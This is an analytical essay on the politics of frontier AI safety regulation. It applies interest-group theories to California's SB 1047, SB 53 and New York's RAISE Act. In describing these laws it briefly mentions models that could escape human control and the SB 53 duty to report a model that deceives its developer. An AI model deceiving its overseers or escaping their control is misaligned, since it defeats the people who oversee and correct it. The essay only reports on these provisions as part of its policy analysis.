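# The politics of regulating frontier AI safety: interest groups, lobbying, public opinion and what can pass

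## Who gains and who pays when AI safety is regulated

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws often identify them by the amount of computation used to train them, for instance more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The companies that train them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others) are called frontier developers. Many researchers and some developers think these models could help someone make a biological weapon or cripple a power grid, or could escape human control. Governments have responded with safety regulation and preparedness measures. Safety regulation places binding duties on developers to prevent severe harm, such as publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents or staying within some limit. Preparedness measures are steps that a government or another body takes to foresee, detect, withstand or respond to harm, and they require little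 or nothing of developers.

Whether a measure becomes law depends a good deal on who opposes it and who notices it. An interest group is an organised body that seeks to influence policy, such as a company, a trade association, a union or a campaign group. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, as distinct from what they tell a pollster. A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a measure, as when a committee chair declines to call a vote or a governor refuses to sign. Political feasibility is the chance that a government adopts a measure in a stated form by a stated date, and then keeps it and carries it out. A measure that is likely to pass but then lose its funding therefore has low feasibility.

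### What a measure asks of developers

The burden on developers ranges from negligible to ruinous, depending on the measure. A government study takes up an interview or two. A testing centre, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), runs experiments on models, and a company that volunteers gives up some staff time and some privacy. A duty to publish a safety plan makes the company write down how it will look for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The expense is mostly clerical until someone enforces the plan. In an audit, an outsider checks the company, which then no longer controls what others learn about it. A licensing rule bars a developer from training or releasing a model until an official agrees, and a halt bans the work altogether.

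The step from audit to licence is probably larger than all the steps below it combined, because a company racing its rivals to release a model may mind a three-month delay far more than any amount of paperwork. Where a measure belongs depends on how it is used, whatever it is called. A testing centre is a preparedness measure if developers use it voluntarily, but it becomes a form of licensing if a law forbids release until the centre has finished its tests.

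### Five firms and 340 million residents

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a democracy often fails to adopt a rule that would do most people more good than it would do a few people harm. In an invented example, a safety rule costs five frontier developers $40 million a year each, and each of 340 million residents values the added safety at $2 a year. The total benefit is $680 million, 3.4 times the total cost of $200 million, but each firm has 20 million times as much at stake as each resident.

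A firm that believes a $5 million campaign would raise the chance of killing the rule by 25 percentage points expects to save $10 million in the first year alone, so it will pay for the campaign even if the other four firms contribute nothing. Even a resident who could decide the outcome alone would spend at most $2 to secure a year of the benefit, which doesn't cover the time it takes to read the bill. In fact her letter won't change the outcome, and if enough other people campaign, she benefits without contributing. Five cents from everyone would raise $17 million, but no individual has a reason to contribute.

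In *collective action*, a dictionary entry on his own theory, Olson (2008) wrote that a group can overcome this difficulty if it is small or if it has selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. A union can make membership a condition of the job, for example, and a medical association can reserve its journals and insurance for members. Five developers meet the first condition. Residents, as residents, meet neither. Nor do consumers, which is why no major country has an organisation that most of them belong to. American industry largely fits the theory. Olson cited a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members.

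The firms also don't have to split the cost of lobbying equally. When some have more at stake than others, the firm with the most to lose pays, and the smaller ones benefit without contributing. An AI start-up that dislikes a bill can usually let a much larger company pay to oppose it.

Olson's theory needs two qualifications when applied to AI. He built it for groups that pursue their members' economic interests, and he warned in a footnote that it was not much use for studying philanthropic or religious bodies. Most groups that campaign for AI safety are closer to the philanthropic kind. Their donors give because they think the danger is grave, and one rich donor can fund an organisation that 340 million residents would not form on their own. Olson also thought that an industry is strongest on questions peculiar to itself, because on questions that divide the whole nation it must face unions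 and other large organised groups. Particular American industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of social welfare. The AI industry's influence therefore depends partly on whether voters and politicians see frontier AI safety as a technical matter for one industry or as a national question.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

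The invented rule puts its costs on a few and spreads its benefits over many. This is one of four combinations that the political scientist James Q. Wilson considered in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). The table lists all four, as given in DeLong's review of the book, *Models of Regulation* (1982), and adds an AI measure to each.

| | A few people gain | Many people gain a little |
|---|---|---|
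| **A few people pay** | *Interest-group politics.* Organised sides fight each other. AI measure: a ban on AI tutors in state schools, which costs developers sales and protects teachers' jobs. | *Entrepreneurial politics.* Only the opponents have an organisation, so somebody must rouse the public. AI measure: compulsory audits of frontier models. |
| **Many people pay a little** | *Client politics.* The winners lobby and hardly anyone objects. AI measure: a federal law that cancels state AI laws and puts nothing in their place. | *Majoritarian politics.* Neither side has much of an organisation. AI measure: a testing centre that taxpayers fund. |

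A teaching sheet, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, gives the standard American examples: telecommunications for interest-group politics, closing tax loopholes for entrepreneurial politics, river and harbour works for client politics, and welfare increases for majoritarian politics. AI cases fit these categories less neatly. For example, a federal law that overrides state laws takes power away from governors, state legislators and state attorneys general, who know how to oppose it.

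A deeper problem with Wilson's scheme is that often nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. The law professor Peter Schuck raised this at the time, and DeLong called it crucial. The problem is acute for frontier AI. An audit rule is nearly all cost if the feared catastrophe was never going to happen, but has an enormous benefit if it averts one, though the people it saves will never know. For a related reason, *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter from a course text on political analysis, drops Wilson's headings and sorts issues by which side has an effective organisation. On this view, who bears a programme's costs is partly a product of politics, and so a poor starting point for explaining politics.

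Both sides of the AI debate try to change how the public sees a safety rule's burdens and benefits. When developers argue that a rule will delay medical cures or let China take the lead, they are telling the public that everyone will bear the burden. When advocates bring a bereaved parent to a hearing, they connect a widely spread benefit to a specific person. Both arguments can be true as well as politically useful. But a measure's place in the table can change during the fight over it, so an analyst who classifies it only at the start will probably be wrong by the end.

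### When an industry wants to be regulated

The firms have opposed the rule so far, but Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that an industry usually obtains regulation itself, and that the regulation then operates mainly for its benefit. A state can compel people, which no company can lawfully do, and an industry with political influence will want that power above all to keep new rivals out. A cash subsidy is less attractive because it draws in newcomers who want a share. The industry gives politicians votes and resources in return, and the public does not resist because no single voter gains enough by studying the question. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. Regulation that is made to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, against the public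 interest is usually called regulatory capture.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) argues that companies that gain from a rule can have allies who support it for moral reasons. As a government economist, Yandle had been surprised to find that companies sometimes feared losing a costly rule. His example was the law that closes bars on Sundays. Baptists argue for it publicly on moral grounds, and bootleggers support it because it shuts their competitors. Yandle noted in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that scholars had since applied the idea to antitrust law and the North American trade agreement. The theory may apply too widely, because almost any rule has some sincere supporter and some firm that gains from it.

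R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies both accounts to AI. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists, mostly sincere, and the established developers as the bootleggers. Those developers face hard competition and know far more about the technology than any official does, and fixed compliance costs would weigh most on their smaller rivals. The institute concludes that private standards and insurers would govern AI better than the state. It makes a good case that established firms have a motive for capture, but showing capture would also require evidence that a firm backed a particular rule, shaped it, and gained from it at a rival's expense. The design of frontier laws also complicates the charge. If a duty begins at 10^26 operations, it falls on the largest developers and exempts start-ups below that threshold. Stigler's own figures show that regulation can favour small firms.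 Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent, because politics gave small firms more weight than the market did.

Wilson thought capture theory much too simple, and a milder version seems safer to apply to AI. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule may do good on balance and still reduce the number of small competitors. For example, large companies can afford tests for new drugs more easily than small ones can, and many smaller banks left the business after the American banking reforms of 2010. An AI audit rule could likewise both reduce the danger and help incumbents.

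Groups other than developers might also capture a regulator. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a newsletter essay written while California's frontier safety bill SB 1047 was pending, describes a hypothetical agency that exists to prevent AI catastrophes but finds few to prevent, and whose staff want to prove their worth. Parents start to replace public schools with AI tutors, which alarms the teachers' unions. The tutors run on the same frontier models whose safety papers the agency has on file. Legislators press the agency, which then raises doubts about the papers, sues, and gets a larger staff the next year. Each step in this scenario depends on the one before. A reader replied beneath the essay that having no agency is also risky, because after a scandal politicians would rush to write a broader and worse law. Both may be right, in which case the timing of a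 rule matters as much as its text.

### Quiet issues and loud ones

The industry is better organised than its opponents, but it does not always win. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2010) studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan and found that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." When an issue gets little public attention, few reporters cover it, and politicians leave the details to committees of experts, many of whom work for the firms or owe their seats to them. Once voters care, and politicians believe that they care, the firms' expertise gives them much less influence.

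The claim draws on takeover law, which is very different from AI regulation, so it needs testing on AI, and Culpepper has since qualified it. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, finds that quiet dealing remained strong after a decade of populism, but that business is more divided, and single giants such as Google and Amazon now have more influence than the old business associations. Governments find divided firms easier to deal with. After the financial crisis, once British banks saw that the government would impose structural reform, each pushed for terms that suited it. Public attention does not always hurt business. Swiss business groups lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but they helped to defeat an inheritance tax by persuading the press that it would destroy small firms. Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, takes a compatible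 view of the United States, arguing that representatives heed their constituents more when business is united, and that companies gain most when they work with think tanks to change public opinion.

R Street Institute cites a Pew survey in which 57 per cent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high and 25 per cent rated the benefits as high. A legislator may still safely ignore this opinion if the issue isn't salient enough to change how any of the 57 per cent vote.

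### Learning about AI before the industry grows too strong

All of these arguments treat an industry's strength as given, but the AI industry's strength has been changing very fast. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) argues that this change is itself the problem. A policymaker does not yet know which rules would be right, and she can learn that mainly by watching people use the technology, which requires the industry to grow. But growth also gives the industry political power, so by the time she knows what to do, she may no longer be able to do it. For a settled technology, the answer would be to regulate well and early. For AI, she must choose between regulating before she knows which rules are right and waiting until she has less power to impose them. Asking the firms is not much help, since they hope to profit and have reason to withhold bad news.

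Callander lists four sources of an industry's political power:

- numbers, meaning the votes within the industry and among its suppliers and customers;
- message, or how much sympathy the public has for it;
- money;
- coverage, by which he means where the votes lie under the electoral rules.

Companies with similar market success can have very different political resources. Frontier developers have a great deal of money but few employees for their size. The Pew figures suggest that their message may be unpopular with the public. Their staff are concentrated in a few places, though data centres and business customers are giving them a presence in many more districts. Money can make up for many of these weaknesses. Callander cites cryptocurrency firms, which became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections.

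He offers two remedies. The first is to separate markets from politics, for instance by giving an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong. Later legislators would struggle to interfere, because most bills in the US Senate need a supermajority to get past a filibuster. He admits that the industry might capture the agency, but thinks a new one built for AI is safer than an old one. The second is to let firms grow rich but spread the sources of political power across different firms, so that the richest companies are not also the ones with the most jobs and the most popular products. A legislature might do this by choosing whether to regulate model makers or application makers. Rival firms would then lobby against each other, and in doing so tell officials things that a united industry would have kept quiet.

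The chapter is a sketch without data, and a legislature would have to pass both remedies through the existing veto points. The filibuster, which would protect an established AI agency, also makes it harder to create one. Callander also leaves out a possibility that Culpepper's work would include, which is that the public may begin to care as AI spreads. Growth gives the industry money, but it also gives voters more reasons to be angry, and a visible disaster could quickly undo years of lobbying. Whether the industry's money or public anger grows faster is an empirical question. Government testing also matters, since a centre that can find dangerous abilities in a laboratory shortens the time a policymaker needs to learn.

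### Three predictions

For a strict rule, such as a licence or a halt, the theories predict early, well-funded opposition from most developers. Opponents need to win at only one veto point, while supporters must get through all of them. *Who has a say in Washington* (Sunlight Foundation, 2014) reports that American interest groups in one large study blocked 74 per cent of the changes they opposed and won barely half of those they favoured. The theories therefore predict that the rule will fail or lose its expensive parts, unless the issue is so salient that politicians fear the voters more than the industry. If a strict rule passed with almost no public attention, that would count against both Olson's and Culpepper's theories. If the leading developers asked for the rule and their rivals bore the cost, that would support Yandle's.

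A mild rule, such as a duty to publish a safety plan and report incidents, costs a large developer little, especially one that already publishes such a plan. The industry should therefore split, with some leading firms accepting or praising the rule while trade groups and investors resist it. The final text should end up close to what the biggest firms already do. If firms instead united and spent heavily to oppose such a rule, that would count against this prediction. It would suggest that they are fighting over what might come next, which would make sense if Callander is right that early rules are the ones a government can still pass.

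A preparedness measure imposes almost no burden on groups that employ lobbyists, so it should meet little organised opposition and should pass most easily as part of a larger bill that will pass anyway. But nobody has a large stake in keeping it either. The theories therefore predict that, after the vote, deadlines will be missed, budgets will be small and programmes will lapse without opposition, except where an agency or contractor depends on the money and will lobby to keep it. These predictions are wrong if developers spend heavily to stop such measures, or if the measures last for years and work without an organised group supporting them.

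## California's SB 1047: a frontier safety bill passed and vetoed in 2024

An early test of these predictions came in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill was stricter than requiring developers to publish a safety plan but milder than requiring a licence. The industry split over it, as the theories predict for a mild rule, but most of the industry opposed it as if it were strict.

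### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, the 10^26 threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model existing at the time.

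The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Under the bill, before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with trade secrets and dangerous details redacted. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. From 2026, an independent auditor would check the developer every year. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. Employees would be able to take concerns, even about models below the threshold, to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner without retaliation.

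The Attorney General could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and then $30 million. A court could also award damages and punitive damages. The bill did not cap these, so they were a greater risk to a rich developer.

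### What Wiener gave up

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. The table compares the version the Assembly committee proposed in June with the one that reached Newsom.

| | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division, funded by fees, under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board and an existing agency |
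| Audit | From 2028, no release without an accredited auditor's certificate | From 2026, a yearly audit but no certificate |
| First penalty | Up to 10 per cent of development cost, excluding labour | Up to 10 per cent of computing cost |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered only if the fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |
| Prices | Developers selling access must publish a uniform price list | No such duty |

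The change to audits was probably the largest concession. Under the June version, a developer could not release a model until a private auditor approved it, which came close to a licence issued by auditors instead of officials. Under the final text, the auditor only reported on what the developer had done. Wiener also removed the threat of perjury charges for false statements to the state.

Open-source developers and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) had objected most strongly to the shutdown duty, arguing that a company cannot switch off copies of its model on other people's computers. The committee narrowed the duty in June, and the final text limited it to models that the developer controls. Another of CalChamber's complaints made the bill stricter. An earlier version had exempted developers from most duties if they certified that a model was harmless before training it.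 CalChamber called this a catch-22, and the committee agreed and removed the exemption.

The August changes came after Anthropic and Microsoft had both proposed substantial amendments, though it is hard to trace each change to one company. Anthropic then cautiously supported the bill. In a letter to Newsom, quoted in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, it called the bill "substantially improved" and said the benefits would probably outweigh the harms, though it was not certain of this. Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed.

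### The two coalitions

In June the committee listed 39 supporters and 19 outright opponents. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. The state council of the Service Employees International Union also supported it, as did many small AI companies and safety research groups. The opponents were mostly trade associations, including some with no obvious stake in frontier AI, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. No leading frontier developer appeared on either list under its own name.

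By the end of August, more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, Pluribus News reported. Opponents now included the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, San Francisco's mayor, and members of Congress such as Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. The bill had also gained well-known supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Elon Musk, who owns the frontier developer xAI. At least 113 current and former employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill.

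The opposition's growth over one summer is a better guide to its strength than a count of organisations, which gives a student club the same weight as a chamber of commerce. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, thought that venture capital firms had mobilised a network of AI companies. If so, they solved the collective action problem that Olson described, because an investor with stakes in dozens of start-ups has reason to pay for a campaign even when each start-up has little.

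### Open models, start-ups and the threshold

Some developers, notably Meta, publish their models' weights (the numbers that training produces) so anyone can download and alter the models. Opponents argued that SB 1047 would end this practice because a developer could be liable for what strangers did with its model. CalChamber (2024) quotes the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who warned that restrictions on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI, and that a kill switch would further hold back students who study open models.

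The final text met the objection about the kill switch by limiting the duty to models under the developer's control, so a downloaded copy needed no switch. It only partly met the objection about liability, because a developer still had to take reasonable care over altered copies, and altering a model takes little data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted OpenAI's claim that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). By comparison, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures that may be unreliable. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee the safety of every altered copy when models are so easy to alter.

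Supporters could reply that reasonable care does not mean guaranteeing safety, and that nobody should publish a model that a stranger can cheaply turn into a weapon, since nobody can recall it afterwards. Few opponents would defend publishing such a model. The two sides disagreed about whether one was likely to exist soon, and about how a jury would interpret "reasonable care" in a field with no settled practice. The worry about juries seems reasonable even to someone who takes the danger seriously.

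CalChamber argued in a coalition letter that vague rules, high compliance costs and liability for other people's misuse made the AI business "too risky in California" for start-ups. But a company that can spend $100 million on training one model is not small. *Support for SB 1047*, the sponsors' website, quotes Imbue, which endorsed the bill even though it thought it might one day build a covered model. Start-ups could still suffer indirectly, because many build on models that larger companies publish and would lose a cheap input if Meta stopped publishing its own. The argument about start-ups therefore depends largely on the one about open models. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, also claimed that the bill would entrench the largest developers, which is hard to reconcile with the opposition of Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies it would have entrenched.

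CalChamber also complained in its letter that the bill regulated a technology instead of its high-risk applications. A small model that helps run a hospital may be more dangerous than a huge one that drafts emails. This is a good argument about ordinary accidents but a weaker one about weapons. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will not register a high-risk application, so only the developer can check beforehand. The committee conceded that computing power was a rough guide to danger and that models at 10^26 operations might be harmless. The bill therefore required a state agency to update the number of operations every year from 2027. But the agency could not lower the $100 million floor, so dangerous models might have fallen below it as computing became cheaper.

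### Four polls, two answers

Both sides commissioned polls, and each got the answer it wanted.

| Who commissioned the poll | Decisive words in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation (late August) | Developers would be liable if they "did not take appropriate precautions" | About 70 per cent support |
| Center for AI Safety | "disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons" | 77 per cent support |
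| Economic Security Project | The same disasters; companies "must add reasonable safeguards" | 78 per cent support |
| CalChamber | "a new California state regulatory agency to determine how AI models can be developed" | 28 per cent support, 46 per cent oppose |

The first three questions described safety tests and catastrophes and gave no argument against the bill. CalChamber left the catastrophes out of its question and told respondents that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that companies might leave the state. It did not mention that the bill exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one. The samples also differed, since the Economic Security Project's pollster, YouGov, surveyed registered voters nationwide.

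The wording probably explains most of the 40-to-50-point gap. Few respondents can have known much about the bill, so they reacted to the description they were given. The polls are decent evidence that people like the idea of safety testing when they aren't told of any drawbacks, but they don't show whether voters would remember the governor's decision at the next election.

### What the lobbying filings show

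Lobbying spending in California reached a record of about $540 million across all industries in 2024, up from $485 million the year before (CalMatters, 2025). The third quarter, in which the legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it, accounted for nearly $168 million. Google reported more than $10.7 million that quarter, the largest quarterly sum from any organisation in a decade (CalMatters, 2024).

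Very little of Google's lobbying money can be traced to SB 1047. About $9.75 million went to two associations that advertised against bills that would make technology companies pay for journalism. Roughly $1 million was left for everything else, and LAist reports that Google's filing listed more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several state agencies. Employers of lobbyists in California report one total for the quarter and need not divide it by bill, so Google may have spent almost nothing on SB 1047 or several hundred thousand dollars. OpenAI's spending is just as hard to divide by bill. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports that the company hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring.

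Campaign donations reveal little more. On 13 September Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor, about $2,700 each on average. The legislature had voted two weeks earlier, and Newsom received none of the money. Some of the most useful help the opponents received, such as letters from members of Congress, may not have involved any spending that a filing would record.

### The votes and the veto

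The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it by 30 to 9 the next day. Senate opposition grew from one vote to nine even as the bill became milder, which suggests that the summer campaign had some effect. Opponents were still far short of a majority in either house. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Assembly's August vote was six short of its threshold, and the legislature let the veto stand.

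Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The first objection suggests that the bill was too narrow and the second that it was too broad. They are consistent only if one thinks, as CalChamber did, that the state should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Newsom rejected two other common objections, saying that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that a California-only law "may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence.

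Concern for the state's economy is the best documented of the other explanations for the veto. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier in September he had told a technology conference that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, had predicted a veto because Newsom saw technology as the crown jewel of the state's economy. Governors of states with far smaller AI industries had similar doubts that year. Colorado's governor reluctantly signed a broad AI law, and Connecticut's governor stopped a similar bill by threatening to veto it.

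The evidence that lobbying led to the veto is mainly that Newsom's reasoning resembles the opponents'. His preference for regulating high-risk uses matches CalChamber's letter. His veto message also praises federal work to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase that appears in CalChamber's summary of the letter Lofgren sent to Wiener in August. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that, when he announced the veto, Newsom said he was working on the issue with Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's best-known critics. The opponents' arguments clearly reached him, but they may have either changed his mind or given him words for a view he already held. The lobbying filings can't show which happened, though private notes or early drafts of the message might.

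Personal ambition is even harder to assess as a motive for the veto. Many commentators expected Newsom to run for president, and a candidate would want the goodwill of technology donors. But ambition could also have led him to sign the bill, which polled well, and he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the preceding month.

Newsom's later conduct better indicates how much the threshold mattered. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that focused on transparency. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that it, too, applied only to companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. So he could accept a threshold based on computing power when the duties attached to it were light.

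## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: narrower laws that passed

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report on how to regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, co-led the work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. In December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, replaced most of a stricter bill passed by the state legislature with provisions from SB 53.

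### From the report to the bill

The experts argued that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and that officials need this knowledge to make good policy. They drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the experts favoured published safety practices, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent evaluations of models. They also told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older technology such as a search engine.

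Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May. That version did not require safety plans, and Wiener added that requirement in July. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that he may have taken the report as a go-ahead.

The committee lists thirteen sets of changes that narrowed the bill between July and early September "to address opposition concerns". The changes removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will send the legislature recommendations every year.

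### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text of SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do if it could, and how they protect its weights from theft. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident involving a weapon, an autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model that escapes control.

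The state sets no minimum standard for the framework, but a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. SB 53 therefore makes voluntary promises enforceable, which also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. A company may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
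|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Before training | Secure the model, build a shutdown capability, publish a safety plan | No separate duty |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
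| Audit | Yearly, by an independent auditor | None, though the developer must describe its use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally | Employees whose work concerns the gravest risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
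| Damages | Available, including punitive damages | None for harm caused by a model |

The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a short report on each model, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or injury. A stolen model may do its damage months later, so a report at the time of the theft would be much more useful. Some reporting is required even if nobody is hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it outside a test in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers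 must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of danger from models they use internally. San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the late changes, therefore slightly overstated the point when it called the result "an exercise in post-disaster documentation".

### Anthropic's endorsement and the trade groups' objections

The committee's September list has more than 50 supporters and nine opponents, four of which would have dropped their opposition if the bill changed. The supporters included labour federations, parents' groups, the University of California, many AI safety organisations and Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta are not on the list. Their absence is only weak evidence that they had accepted the bill, because large developers can leave public objections to their trade associations. Both companies were also missing from the equivalent list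 in June 2024, yet they opposed SB 1047 that summer.

Anthropic told the legislature that SB 53 relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." It said the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did, and that without a law, developers could be tempted to cut back their safety programmes to compete. The argument is reasonable, and it also serves Anthropic's interests, since a company that already pays for safety work benefits when its rivals must do the same. Yandle's theory fits to that extent, but the law does little to shut out competitors because its revenue threshold spares most newcomers.

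CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed SB 53 in a joint letter unless it was amended. They objected that a "paperwork error" could cost $1 million, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They considered quarterly summaries of internal risks unnecessary and feared that hackers or foreign governments might obtain them. They also wanted the bill to state that developers are not responsible for models that third parties have substantially modified, and they saw no reason for a whistleblower law specific to one industry.

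The three groups' main complaint was that SB 53 exempted small developers. A year earlier, CalChamber had warned that SB 1047 would drive start-ups out of California. The groups said their position was consistent because the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built powerful models with a small organisation. Newsom's experts had strengthened their case by cautioning against thresholds based on developer size. The objection has some force, since a laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue would escape the main duties. But removing the revenue test would have put more small companies under the reporting rules that the groups considered too heavy.

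### Why Newsom signed

The two bills had different outcomes because of the governor, as support in the legislature hardly changed. The Senate gave final approval to SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, one fewer on each side than for SB 1047. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) recorded the Assembly's vote, before a roll call was available, as 45 to 7, with three fewer votes in favour than SB 1047 received.

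A split in the industry is the weakest explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic and Elon Musk had both come to support SB 1047, and he vetoed it anyway. Anthropic supported SB 53 more warmly in 2025, but it said this was because the bill's duties were lighter.

The experts' report probably mattered more. It gave Wiener a text to follow and let Newsom sign a bill based on advice he had commissioned. The law adopts key elements of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But where the experts' advice would have meant heavier duties, the legislature chose lighter ones. It dropped audits even though the experts had stressed independent evaluation, and it kept a revenue threshold that they had advised against.

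The narrower duties therefore best explain why Newsom signed SB 53. His main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models. That objection applies at least as strongly to SB 53, so he can't have signed because Wiener had addressed it. Hochul's choices in New York support the same conclusion. She hadn't commissioned the California report, but she too rejected a ban on risky releases and accepted disclosure requirements. This isn't independent evidence, though, because she was copying a law that the report had shaped.

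### The RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it

Alex Bores, a Democratic New York State Assembly member, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, and both houses passed it in June. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage). Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described the ban as a way to make companies follow their own policies, since a developer whose tests found such a risk could not release the model.

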